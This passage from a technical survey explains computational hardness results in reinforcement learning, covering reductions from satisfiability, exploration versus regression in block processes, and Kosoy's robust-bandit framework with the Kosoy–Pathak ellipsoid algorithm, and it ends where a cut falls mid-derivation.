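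The linear model restricts everything that can happen in the environment, but a much weaker assumption restricts only the optimal values. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that an optimal agent expects to collect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the same quantity if its first action is $a$. Suppose both are linear in $d$ known features, with unknown coefficients. An agent that knew the coefficients could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest $Q^*$. Du and colleagues proved in 2021 that a number of samples polynomial in $d$ and $H$ is enough to find a good policy, but their algorithm was not computationally efficient.

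### From a logical formula to a decision process

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022) proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless NP = RP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes" and with only a limited chance of wrongly answering "no". Most computer scientists believe that RP is smaller than NP.

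The result holds even when there are only two actions, each action leads to a predictable next state, and only the rewards are random. The learner has a simulator, which also gives it the features of any state and action. Each answer from the simulator counts as one step of computation. The learner only has to find a policy whose value is within 1/4 of the best.

The proof starts from a formula with $v$ true-or-false variables, made of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Either exactly one assignment of truth values satisfies all the clauses, or none does. Valiant and Vazirani had shown that deciding which is the case is still intractable unless NP = RP. Kane and colleagues turn the formula into a decision process with three actions:

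1. Each state has an assignment $w$ and a step number $l$. The first assignment makes every variable false.
2. In each state, the process picks the first clause that $w$ violates. The three actions flip the three variables in that clause.
3. The episode ends when $w$ satisfies the formula or when $l$ reaches $H$.
4. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 with probability $g(l,w)$, and otherwise 0.

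Let $w^*$ be the satisfying assignment, and let $\text{dist}(w,w^*)$ be the number of variables on which $w$ and $w^*$ differ. With a parameter $r$, the probability is

$$g(l,w) = \left(1 - \frac{l + \text{dist}(w,w^*)}{H+v}\right)^r$$

If no assignment satisfies the formula, all rewards are 0.

Suppose a formula on three variables contains all eight possible clauses except "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$ or not $x_3$". Each clause excludes one assignment, so only "all true" satisfies the formula. With $r = 2$ and $H = 9$, an agent that starts three flips away from the solution has $g = (1 - 3/12)^2 = 0.5625$. If it makes $x_1$ true, it has used one step and is two flips away, so $g$ is still 0.5625. The next violated clause is "not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$". Flipping $x_2$ or $x_3$ brings the agent closer to the solution, but flipping $x_1$ back wastes two steps, and $g$ falls to $(1 - 5/12)^2 \approx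 0.34$.

Every violated clause contains at least one variable whose value differs from the solution's. The agent can therefore always get one flip closer to the solution in one step, which keeps $l + \text{dist}$ constant. No policy can lower this sum, so $V^*(s) = g(l,w)$.

This value is linear in suitable features. Write "true" as 1 and "false" as $-1$. The distance is then $(v - \sum_i w_i w_i^*)/2$, and $g$ is a polynomial of degree $r$ in the entries of $w^*$. For the starting state in the example, multiplying out gives

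$$V^* = \frac{111 - 10.5\,(w_1^* + w_2^* + w_3^*) + 0.5\,(w_1^*w_2^* + w_1^*w_3^* + w_2^*w_3^*)}{144}$$

With all three entries equal to 1, this is $81/144 = 0.5625$, as before. The features are 111, $-10.5$ and 0.5, each divided by 144. They depend only on the state, so anyone can compute them. The unknown coefficients are the entries of $w^*$ and their products. In general there are at most $2v^r$ features, which is polynomial in $v$ for fixed $r$.

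To decide whether the formula has a solution, we run the supposed fast learner and simulate its environment. We can compute the transitions and features from the formula, and we can check whether an assignment satisfies it. We can't compute only the rewards for unsuccessful episodes, which depend on the distance to a solution we don't know, so we always return 0 for these.

The learner almost never has a chance to notice. Kane and colleagues set $H = v^r$. With $v = 100$ and $r = 8$, an episode that doesn't reach the satisfying assignment has a true chance of reward of at most about $10^{-112}$. The process has about $2 \times 10^{16}$ features, so a learner that takes one step per feature would see such a reward with probability below $10^{-95}$. For a learner that takes $d^q$ steps, they choose $r = 8q$, which again makes these rewards too rare to matter. An agent that reaches the assignment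 gets a reward with probability close to 1, so a policy within 1/4 of the best must reach it. We answer "yes" if the learner's policy does, and "no" otherwise.

An efficient low-regret learner is impossible here for the same reason. Its average regret would fall below 1/4 after polynomially many episodes, which it could achieve only by reaching the satisfying assignment.

### Exponential time

In the first proof, Kane and colleagues could derive only a quasi-polynomial lower bound of roughly $d^{\log d/\log\log d}$ steps. Unsuccessful episodes have a small chance of reward, and a learner with somewhat more than polynomial time would eventually see such rewards and could learn from them. The proof assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables.

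Under the same hypothesis, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, showed that the learner needs time of about

$$\exp\left(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4})\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If we ignore these factors and $H$ is at least as large as $d$, the bound is only about 22,000 steps for $d = 10^4$, but $10^{43}$ for $d = 10^8$.

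It was difficult to make the rewards for unsuccessful episodes exponentially small while keeping the optimal values low-degree polynomials. The 2023 proof does this by dividing the episode into rounds. Each round multiplies the chance of reward by a low-degree polynomial that depends on the number of flips in that round, and the product of many such factors can be exponentially small. The factors from completed rounds are known numbers, so only the current round's factor involves the unknown solution, and the value stays linear in a small number of features.

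Two further changes keep the optimal policy simple and prevent the learner from avoiding the penalty. Flips are penalized more in later rounds, so an optimal agent corrects every variable in the first round. The process also keeps presenting violated clauses whose variables the agent hasn't yet flipped, and the agent must flip a variable in each. Kane and colleagues use formulas in which each variable appears in only a few clauses and, if the formula is unsatisfiable, every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. An agent that hasn't found the solution must then make many flips in every round.

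The best known algorithms run in time of about $\exp(\min(d, \sqrt{H}))$, again up to logarithms in the exponent. If $d$ is at least $H^{\log H}$, a second lower bound of about $\exp(\sqrt{H})$ nearly matches this.

The problem is hard only because the rewards are noisy. If rewards are deterministic, an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy solves it in time of order $dH$. In the example, if an unsuccessful episode gave a reward of exactly $g(l,w)$ instead of a reward of 1 with that probability, a single reward would reveal the exact distance between $w$ and $w^*$. This distance gives a linear equation for the entries of $w^*$, and about $v$ independent equations would determine the solution. When the reward is random, the learner could infer the distance only from rewards of 1, which it never sees.

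### A comparison class of very simple policies

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^\pi$-Realizability*, studied whether learning becomes easier when the benchmark is a class of simple policies instead of the optimal policy used so far. Their learner must come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy in a given class $\Pi$, assuming that the value of every policy in $\Pi$ is linear in known features. This assumption lies between two others. If only the optimal values are linear, learning is intractable, as above. If the values of all policies are linear, a learner with a simulator can solve the problem in polynomial time.

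Karimi and Tan proved that the intermediate problem is NP-hard for $\epsilon \leq 0.05$, even with a simulator, deterministic transitions and two actions. In their process, the agent makes variable $h$ of a formula true or false at step $h$, and its reward at the end is the share of clauses it has satisfied. For the formula "($x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$) and (not $x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$)", the choices false, true, false satisfy only the second clause and earn 1/2. The process for this formula is a binary tree with 15 states.

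The policies in $\Pi$ are greedy with respect to a score that is linear in a second set of features. In this construction, the score at step $h$ depends only on the sign of the policy's $h$-th parameter, so each policy makes a fixed sequence of $n$ choices, one per variable. These are the open-loop policies of the password machine, but here the learner also has helpful features, and the reward depends on how close an attempt was.

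To make the values linear, Karimi and Tan include one feature for the number of clauses already satisfied and one for each possible clause that may still be undecided. The coefficient for an undecided clause is 1 if the policy's remaining choices will satisfy it and 0 otherwise. The number of features grows on the order of $n^3$, from 27 for three variables to about 1.3 million for a hundred.

A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger share, even for formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once. For such a formula the best policy in $\Pi$ earns 1, so a learner within 0.05 of it would satisfy at least 95 percent of the clauses, which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee unless P = NP. If $\Pi$ contains softmax policies, which choose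 actions at random but prefer those with higher scores, the randomised exponential time hypothesis implies that learning takes time of about $\exp(d^{1/3})$, up to logarithms in the exponent.

In this proof, the learner gets all the data it needs. After each of the two possible first actions, the features list the clauses that remain, and the two lists together reveal the whole formula. A learner with unlimited computing time could then find the best policy without trying anything else.

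The cryptographic argument for contextual bandits didn't apply to classes too simple to compute pseudorandom functions. Here each policy only plays back $n$ stored bits, but finding the best list of bits is NP-hard because the environment evaluates a formula. So in reinforcement learning, limiting the computing power of the comparison policies is not enough to make low regret feasible, because the environment has to be simple as well.

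Karimi and Tan use one set of features to define the policies and another to express their values. They leave open whether the problem remains hard when the two sets must be the same.

### States that the agent cannot see

In a partially observable decision process, the agent's observations may reveal little about the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed, according to Moitra, that optimal planning in such a process is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and it contains NP. The best action may depend on the entire history, so natural planning methods take exponential space.

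Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi found that unless the exponential time hierarchy collapses, which complexity theorists consider unlikely, some of these processes have no near-optimal policy with a polynomial-size description. In those processes, every polynomial-time policy does noticeably worse than the optimum. Low regret against polynomial-time policies is then a weaker requirement than low regret against the optimal policy, which is a reason to prefer it as a benchmark.

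Observations in these hard examples carry no information about the state. Golowich and his co-authors therefore assume observability, meaning that clearly different distributions over states produce clearly different distributions over observations. Under this assumption, old observations matter less and less over time, so the agent can plan using only a short window of recent actions and observations. With two actions and five observations, a window of ten steps has $10^{10}$ possible contents. The resulting planning and learning algorithms take quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The exponential time hypothesis implies that planning can't be much faster, even if the agent sees the true state at random moments.

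Jin and colleagues showed that polynomially many samples are enough under a related condition on the observations, provided that the learner has an oracle for optimistic planning. This oracle takes a set of candidate processes and returns the highest value that any policy achieves in any of them. Moitra considers this computation even harder than ordinary planning.

### Exploration can be harder than prediction

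The hardness results above concern processes whose rules the learner can inspect. A different obstacle arises when the learner has to explore. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies this obstacle in block Markov decision processes. The learner sees images, each generated by one of a few hidden states, and the hidden state determines what happens next. An unknown function, the decoder, maps each image to its hidden state. The learner knows only that the decoder belongs to some class $\Phi$. The number of episodes the learner needs is polynomial in $\log|\Phi|$ and the size of the hidden process, and doesn't depend on the number of images.

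In the associated prediction problem, regression, the learner receives images with labels whose average depends only on the situation, and must predict the average label of a new image. Learning to act in a block process is at least as hard. For decoders as rich as neural networks, prediction is hard under cryptographic assumptions, so reinforcement learning is too. Golowich and colleagues asked whether learning to act is harder than predicting even where prediction is feasible.

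Their simplest example has a secret key $s$ of $n$ bits, two situations and two steps. All sums are modulo 2:

1. The process picks a situation $b$, 0 or 1, by coin toss.
2. The agent sees an image with three parts: a random string $u$, the bit $\langle u,s\rangle + b + e$, and an encrypted copy of $b$. Here $\langle u,s\rangle$ is the parity with key $s$ applied to $u$, and the noise $e$ is 1 with probability $1/2 - \delta$.
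3. The agent chooses $a$, 0 or 1, the situation changes to $b + a$, and the agent sees a new image from it.

The encrypted copy always lets someone with the key read the situation, but it is useless without the key. An agent that recognises the situation can always reach situation 0 by choosing $a = b$. The task is to find a policy that reliably reaches situation 0.

Suppose someone labels each image with $b$ and is right with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$. Adding the label to the second part of the image cancels $b$ and leaves a noisy parity of the key, which is correct with probability $1/2 + 2\delta\epsilon$. The agent has no labels, so it can apparently only compare the two images from one episode. Adding the two images and the agent's action also cancels $b$, but the noise from both images remains, so the resulting parity is correct with probability $1/2 + 2\delta^2$.

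With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, the two probabilities are 0.505 and 0.5002. The number of observations needed to detect an advantage over 0.5 grows with the inverse square of that advantage, so the agent needs about 625 times as much data as the labelled learner, which is still a polynomial factor. Golowich and colleagues assume, however, that the computing time needed to learn a noisy parity grows faster than any polynomial in $1/\delta$. Under this assumption, for suitable values of $\delta$, exploration takes longer than regression by more than any polynomial factor in the problem size.

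In this example, an agent that acts at random still reaches each situation half the time. The full proof uses longer episodes, in which random actions explore badly. It also needs a new lemma, because the images in an episode share a hidden situation, so their noise is not independent. The theorem compares running times and doesn't show that regression is fast. It also covers only regression on data that some policy could produce in one of these processes, although Golowich and colleagues argue that a learning algorithm is unlikely to generate any other kind.

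The second theorem is about earning reward, and it gives the learner a regression oracle. It assumes a pseudorandom permutation (a reversible pseudorandom function) that even algorithms with nearly exponential time can't break. In some block processes, a learner then needs exponential time unless it asks the oracle for exponentially precise answers. The oracle doesn't help because, in these processes, every fixed sequence of actions leads to each situation equally often. In the two-step example, $b$ is a coin toss, so $b + a$ is too, whichever action the agent fixes in advance. The learner therefore can't produce labels that differ between situations, and the best prediction for any query is a constant.

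Regression is enough in three special cases:

- In contextual bandits, episodes have only one step, so random actions explore everything.
- If the learner starts with a data set that covers all the situations well, it doesn't need to explore.
- If the hidden process is deterministic, different action sequences lead to different situations, and the learner can use the sequence itself as a label.

### Which oracle is enough

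*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) identifies two-context regression as the weakest oracle that suffices for exploration in block processes. Exploration here means finding a set of policies such that, for each situation, one of them reaches it about as often as possible. In two-context regression, each example has two images, and the average label depends on the situations of both. The paper calls ordinary regression one-context regression.

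Two-context regression is sufficient because it lets the learner create its own labels. The learner gives the oracle pairs of consecutive images, labelled 1, and pairs whose second image comes from another episode, labelled 0. The predictor then estimates how likely one image is to follow another. If two images are about equally likely to follow every earlier image, the learner groups them as the same situation. It rewards itself for reaching that group, finds a policy that does so, and moves on to the next step of the episode.

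Two-context regression is also necessary, because a learner that can explore can be used to solve it. Given an example with images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and label $y$, we build a two-step episode. The learner sees $x_1$ and chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1. It then sees $x_2$ with probability $1 - (a-y)^2$, and otherwise a blank. If the label is 1 in 70 percent of such cases, choosing 0.7 leads to $x_2$ with probability 0.79, while choosing 1 does so with probability 0.7. To reach a given situation as often as possible, the learner must therefore predict the average label. This yields one predictor for each situation of $x_2$, and one-context regression can pick the right one. The argument requires the mild condition that the process allows two extra situations the learner can always recognise, such as the blank.

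A learner that can return to any image it has seen needs only one-context regression. In the two-step example, it could return to the same first image many times, try both actions, and label each new image with the action that produced it. Since $b$ is now fixed, the two labels correspond exactly to the two situations. Rohatgi and Foster's algorithm similarly returns to one of many earlier images at random and trains a predictor to recognise, from the new image alone, which earlier image and action it came from. Because exploration without resets is harder than one-context regression, resets have a provable computational benefit. One-context regression may not be the weakest oracle here, since Rohatgi and Foster proved only that its noise-free version is necessary.

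Resets don't help enough in low-rank processes, a more general class. These follow the linear model of the dynamics described earlier, except that the learner has to find the features itself from a known class. Rohatgi and Foster constructed examples in which the decoder only checks on which side of a plane a vector lies. One-context regression for such decoders has a polynomial-time algorithm, but exploration is intractable even with resets if the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. Its hardness follows from that of finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices. In a block process, the probability of an image depends on the past only through the image's own situation. In these examples, that probability can depend on the image in any way, so the decoder no longer determines the average of the label "came from this earlier image". The tractability of the linear model therefore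 depends heavily on being given the right features.

### The obstacles compared

The table classifies each obstacle by the kind of help that would remove it. With a planning obstacle, the learner would fail even if it could look up every rule of the process. With a prediction obstacle, it can't generalise from labelled images. With an exploration obstacle, it could learn from good labels but can't produce them by acting.

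| Setting | Assumption | Conclusion | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal values linear in known features (Kane and colleagues, 2022) | NP differs from RP | No polynomial-time learner | Planning |
| The same, with a longer game (Kane and colleagues, 2023) | Randomised exponential time hypothesis | Time about $\exp(\min(d^{1/4}, H^{1/4}))$ | Planning |
| Linear values for a class of greedy policies (Karimi and Tan) | P differs from NP | No polynomial-time learner within 0.05 of the best policy in the class | Planning |
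| Linear values for a class of softmax policies (Karimi and Tan) | Randomised exponential time hypothesis | Time about $\exp(d^{1/3})$ | Planning |
| Partly hidden states with informative observations (Moitra) | Exponential time hypothesis | Quasi-polynomial time needed | Planning |
| Block process with decoders as rich as neural networks (Golowich and colleagues) | Regression is intractable for these decoders | No polynomial-time learner | Prediction |
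| Block process, compared with regression (Golowich and colleagues) | Very noisy parities are hard to learn | Exploration slower than regression by any chosen polynomial factor | Exploration |
| Block process with a regression oracle (Golowich and colleagues) | Strong pseudorandom permutations exist | Exponential time or exponentially precise answers needed | Exploration |
| Low-rank process with resets (Rohatgi and Foster) | Continuous learning with errors is hard | No polynomial-time exploration, though regression is easy | Exploration |

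## How does the learning-theoretic agenda look for guarantees that are both broad and tractable?

Kosoy wants regret bounds that hold in environments as rich as the real world, for learners that a real computer can run. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's updated account of the programme, explains why these two aims conflict. To do nearly as well as possible whichever of its hypotheses is true, a learner must be able to find a nearly optimal policy for each one. This usually requires hypotheses simple enough for the learner to simulate. But the real world contains people, companies and other AI systems that are at least as complex as the learner, so the true environment is not among its hypotheses.

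More computing power does not remove the problem. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, then Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. Even AIXI, which considers every computable environment, has this difficulty, because a world that contains a second AIXI is not computable. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed giving all agents a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about agents that use the same oracle. But many reflective oracles exist, and the proposal works only if every agent has the same one, so someone would have to coordinate their designs in advance.

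Kosoy's programme looks for a richer language for hypotheses in which planning stays feasible. It also lets hypotheses describe only part of the world.

### A frugal universal prior

A prior assigns each hypothesis a probability before the learner sees any data. AIXI's prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff, covers all programs and gives shorter ones more probability. Schmidhuber (2002) argued that this prior also needs a constraint on computing resources, and that earlier priors based on polynomial time limits had no plausible justification. He proposed the speed prior. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, priors of this kind typically lead to agents that are computable but still intractable.

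Planning and learning are fast in small Markov decision processes, but these processes can't describe much, and the usual priors over them don't favour simple hypotheses. A world of 20 objects with 10 possible states each has $10^{20}$ joint states, far too many for value iteration.

Kosoy is looking for something in between, which she calls a frugal universal prior. It needs four properties:

1. Hypotheses that are simpler to describe get more probability.
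2. The hypotheses include sophisticated models that apply to the real world.
3. For each hypothesis, the learner can find an approximately optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
4. If there are no traps, a polynomial-time learner has a good regret bound.

One candidate language, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large decision processes out of small ones with two operations. The first combines parts that don't interact, and the second arranges processes in a hierarchy of time scales. If the 20 objects don't affect one another, a description needs only 20 small tables of 10 states, and planning can treat them separately. Computing an optimal policy takes time polynomial in the length of the description, so the language has the third property. But objects in the real world interact, so the language probably needs more operations.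 As of 2023, nobody had proved regret bounds for it, even for learners with unlimited computing time.

String machines, another candidate, are automata built from diagrams used in category theory. The unrestricted version is too expressive because it can express any program, but it can be limited in natural ways. It is unclear how much the limited versions can express, and *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists algorithms for acting and learning with them as future work. A third candidate, infra-Bayesian logic, combines logic with sets of probability distributions. Its higher-order version, which is the natural one for describing decision processes, still lacks a complete definition.

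Kosoy also considers it plausible that deep learning already approximates a frugal universal prior, in which case a theory of deep learning would reveal what that prior is. She gives this route lower priority because many academics already work on it and because breakthroughs might speed up AI capabilities.

The fourth property needs a more careful definition of a good regret bound. The password machine described earlier rules out the natural choice, a bound that grows polynomially with the length of the environment's description. Kosoy proposes dividing the description into a structured part and a random part. Suppose a program $p$ with input $y$ produces the description, and the combined length of $p$ and $y$ is within a few bits of the shortest possible. The length of the shortest such $p$ is called the description's sophistication. For a password machine, $p$ contains the general rules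 of such machines and $y$ is the password, so the sophistication stays small however long the password is. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that depends on the two parts differently, so that a learner isn't expected to find random information quickly. The key of a pseudorandom function is also random information, although there the obstacle is computing time, not data. No one has proved such a bound in the general case.

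### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Even a frugal universal prior wouldn't contain an exact model of a world with equally complex agents in it, but a partial hypothesis doesn't have to be exact. For the letter sorter, one might be "at least 60 percent of letters belong in the London bin, whatever else happens". This leaves open the exact percentage, where the other letters go, and whether the pattern changes from day to day. Any process that meets the 60 percent minimum satisfies the hypothesis, including one controlled by an agent much cleverer than the sorter.

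Formally, a partial hypothesis $h$ assigns to each arm $x$ a credal set $h(x)$. This is a nonempty closed set of probability distributions over outcomes that is also convex, so any mixture of two distributions in the set is in the set too. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term. Kosoy's framework of robust bandits turns the idea into a game against an adversary. The learner knows the class $H$ of hypotheses but not which $h^* \in H$ is true. In each round:

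1. The learner picks an arm $x_t$.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in $h^*(x_t)$.
3. The learner sees an outcome $y_t$ drawn from that distribution and earns $r(x_t, y_t)$, where it knows the function $r$.

An arm's value under a hypothesis is the expected reward that it guarantees:

$$v_h(x) = \min \left\{\, \mathbb{E}_P[r(x,y)] \,:\, P \in h(x) \,\right\}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over outcomes $y$ drawn from $P$. Under the London hypothesis, the London bin has value 0.6 and every other bin has value 0. Let $V^*$ be the highest value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The robust regret is

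$$R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\right]$$

The benchmark is what someone could guarantee who knew $h^*$ but couldn't predict the adversary's choices within it.

This resolves the problem of Alice and Bob in the important case of zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose they play rock-paper-scissors, and each has the hypothesis that the other may do anything. This hypothesis is true, and neither has to simulate the other. Playing the three moves with equal probability guarantees an average score of zero. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that in any zero-sum game, two such learners converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. This requires that they can randomise and that their hypothesis classes include the relevant hypotheses. What happens in other games is largely an open question.

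### Robust regret compared with regret against a policy class

In the earlier environment with a hidden key $s$, the right answer to each context $x$ is the pseudorandom bit $f_s(x)$, and every efficient learner has regret of about $T/2$ against the class of all polynomial-time policies. Suppose instead that the learner's only hypothesis is that either answer may be right in any round, and that each arm is a probability of answering 1. An arm of 0.8 guarantees an average reward of only 0.2, because the right answer might always be 0. The best arm is 0.5, which guarantees 0.5. The benchmark over $T$ rounds is therefore $T/2$, and a learner that tosses a fair coin each round has zero robust regret.

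The drawback is that low robust regret may be a weak guarantee. If the right answer happened to be 1 in every round, the coin-tosser would still have zero robust regret, even though a policy that always answered 1 would earn twice as much.

A richer hypothesis class $H$ makes the guarantee more informative, because the guarantee must hold for every hypothesis in $H$ that the environment satisfies. But if $H$ also contained, for every key $s$, the hypothesis that the answers come from $f_s$, the benchmark would rise to $T$ and no efficient learner could reach it. Partial hypotheses don't overcome this cryptographic obstacle, but they let the theorist leave out hypotheses that are too hard to learn and still assume nothing false about the world.

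Robust regret also removes the need to choose between ordinary regret and policy regret, because the best arm guarantees at least $V^*$ on average in every round, whether the history is the learner's own or the one that would have resulted from always playing that arm.

The smoothed adversaries discussed earlier are a special case, because the distributions whose density stays below a given limit form a credal set. With smoothed adversaries, the learner knows this set in advance and competes with the best policy in hindsight, whereas in robust bandits it has to learn the set but competes with a weaker benchmark.

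Another response to a false hypothesis class is to let regret grow with the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. One could aim for a bound with a sublinear term plus $T$ times this distance. At a distance of 0.02, the second term permits a regret of 20,000 over a million rounds. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that one can express this aim with a more general kind of partial hypothesis, so the two approaches are compatible.

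The first regret bounds in this framework did not account for computing time. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy proved that the best achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a large class of problems that generalises stochastic linear bandits. In 2025, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, extended the framework to problems that include reinforcement learning with small tables of states. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak took up the computational complexity of the bandit problem, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* had listed as an open direction.

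### Linear robust bandits

In the case that Kosoy and Pathak solve, an arm $x$ is a point in a ball with $d_X$ dimensions and an outcome $y$ is a point in a ball with $d_D$ dimensions. Rescaling gives both balls radius 1. The reward is a known linear function, $r(x,y) = a^\top x + b^\top y$. A hypothesis consists of matrices $B$ and $C$ and a vector $d$, and it requires the mean outcome $m$ to satisfy

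$$Cm + Bx + d = 0$$

The adversary may choose any distribution whose mean meets this condition, and may change it every round.

For example, let the arm be a number $x$ between $-1$ and 1, let the outcome be a point $(y_1, y_2)$ in the unit disc, and let the reward be $y_1 + y_2$. Suppose the true hypothesis is that the mean of $y_1$ equals $0.8x$, and the only constraint on $y_2$ is that the point must stay in the disc. With arm $x = 1$, the mean of $y_1$ is 0.8 and that of $y_2$ can be anywhere from $-0.6$ to 0.6, so the guaranteed expected reward is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. No other arm guarantees as much, and arm 0 guarantees only $-1$.

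A further condition, transversality, excludes hypotheses whose solutions barely touch the edge of the outcome ball. If the hypothesis fixes $y_1$ at 0.999, $y_2$ can go as low as about $-0.045$, but at 0.99 it can reach $-0.141$. So a tiny error in the learner's estimate of $y_1$ would cause a much larger error in the guaranteed reward. A number $S$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the hypotheses are from this case, and the regret bound grows as $S$ shrinks.

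### Learning the constraints with an ellipsoid

The vector $w = (1, x, y)$ combines the number 1, an arm $x$ and an outcome $y$. It has $q = 1 + d_X + d_D$ entries, which is four in the example. The constraints are linear equations in these entries, so their solutions form a subspace $\mathcal{L}$. For every arm, setting $y$ to the arm's mean outcome gives a vector in $\mathcal{L}$.

The learner may never discover all of $\mathcal{L}$. If the adversary only ever uses part of it, the learner can't tell that the rest exists, but doesn't need to. Without noise, it could simply record the directions it has seen. Since single outcomes are noisy, it instead keeps an ellipsoid, the set of vectors with $w^\top V^{-1} w \leq 1$ for a matrix $V$ that starts as the identity matrix divided by $n$. The first algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak repeats the following steps in blocks of $n$ rounds:

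1. For each arm, consider the outcomes $y$ for which $(1, x, y)$ lies in the ellipsoid.
2. If some arm has no such outcome, play that arm for the whole block. Otherwise, play the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its outcomes in the ellipsoid.
3. Average the outcomes of the block into $\bar{y}$. If $\bar{w} = (1, x, \bar{y})$ lies outside the ellipsoid, add $\bar{w}\bar{w}^\top$ to $V$, which stretches the ellipsoid just enough to include it.

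In the example with $n = 10{,}000$, the ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 0.01 and contains no vector whose first coordinate is 1. Suppose the learner begins with arm 1 and the adversary gives the outcome $(0.8, 0.6)$ throughout the block. The ellipsoid then includes that outcome for arm 1 but still has none for arms far from 1. In the next block, the learner tries arm $-1$ and gets $(-0.8, -0.6)$. The ellipsoid now contains an outcome for every arm $x$, close to $(0.8x, 0.6x)$. Arm 1 appears to guarantee 1.4, so the learner plays it.

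If the adversary now switches to $(0.8, -0.6)$, the learner earns only 0.2 per round. The average lies outside the ellipsoid, so the learner adds it. It then expects about 0.2 from arm 1 in the worst case, still more than from any other arm, so it keeps playing arm 1, and the adversary has no worse outcome to choose.

The learner is optimistic, since it counts an outcome as possible only once the data support it. Whenever a block's average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid, the learner earned at least the worst case it expected, which was nearly $V^*$ or more. The shortfall from $V^*$ is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ per round, because averaging $n$ outcomes leaves noise of that size.

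A block whose average lies outside the ellipsoid may lose up to a constant amount in every round. This happens only on the order of $\log n$ times, since each stretch more than doubles the determinant of $V$, which can't grow without limit. Leaving out constants, the total regret is

$$n \log n + \frac{T}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and $n = T^{2/3}$ makes both terms about $T^{2/3}$. For the example, the proof allows up to 123 stretches with $n = 10{,}000$. A million rounds contain only 100 such blocks, so the bound guarantees nothing at that horizon.

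### Ending a block early

The waste in this algorithm is that the learner stays with a bad arm for a full block even if the first few outcomes already look very different from what it expected. The improved algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak doesn't exclude outcomes outside the ellipsoid but adds a penalty to their reward. Let $p(x,y) = w^\top V^{-1} w$, which is large if the data give little support to outcome $y$ for arm $x$. The learner plays the arm with the highest score

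$$U(x) = \min_{y} \left[\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y) \,\right]$$

where the minimum is over all outcomes and $\lambda$ is about $\sqrt{T}$.

To see why this works, suppose that an outcome's reward is at most $c\sqrt{p}$ below the guaranteed value $v^*(x)$, for some constant $c$. Kosoy and Pathak prove that this holds with high probability, with $c$ depending on the dimensions, on $S$ and logarithmically on $T$. Then for every arm and outcome

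$$r + \lambda p \;\geq\; v^*(x) + \lambda p - c\sqrt{p} \;\geq\; v^*(x) - \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}$$

The last step holds because $\lambda p - c\sqrt{p}$ is lowest at $\sqrt{p} = c/(2\lambda)$. The highest score is therefore at least $V^* - c^2/(4\lambda)$. Since the score of the chosen arm $x$ is at most $r(x,y) + \lambda p(x,y)$ for any outcome $y$,

$$V^* - r(x,y) \leq \lambda\, p(x,y) + \frac{c^2}{4\lambda}$$

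The learner can compute the first term on the right while it plays. It applies the inequality to the average of the $n$ outcomes in the current block and ends the block once $n\,p$ reaches 1. At that point $n\,p$ is at most 4, so a block loses at most $4\lambda$, plus $c^2/(4\lambda)$ per round. The learner then adds $n\bar{w}\bar{w}^\top$ to $V$, which now starts as the identity matrix. As before, the determinant at least doubles with every completed block, so there are about $\log T$ blocks. The regret is about $\lambda \log T + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$ makes this of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms.

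In the example, the outcome $(0.8, 0.6)$ for arm 1 has $p = 3$ at the start, so the first block ends after one round instead of 10,000. If the learner kept playing arm 1 and getting this outcome, the blocks would last 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. The learner can therefore react quickly to unfamiliar outcomes and still use long blocks when nothing changes.

Stochastic linear bandits are a special case, so no learner can improve on $\sqrt{T}$ by more than logarithmic factors. However, the constants in the proven bound are large. With $S = 1/2$, the bound for the small example drops below the largest possible loss only after about two trillion rounds. The learner may do much better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

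Kosoy and Pathak disclose that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the improvement from $T^{2/3}$ to $\sqrt{T}$ when they gave it their notes. They say they also had AI models draft the detailed proofs and then revised the drafts over several rounds.

### Why each step takes polynomial time

Updating $V$ and checking when to end a block are routine matrix calculations. The difficult step is choosing the arm, because it means maximising, over all arms, a score that is itself a minimum over outcomes. The solution is to rewrite the minimum as a maximum. For any vector $w$,

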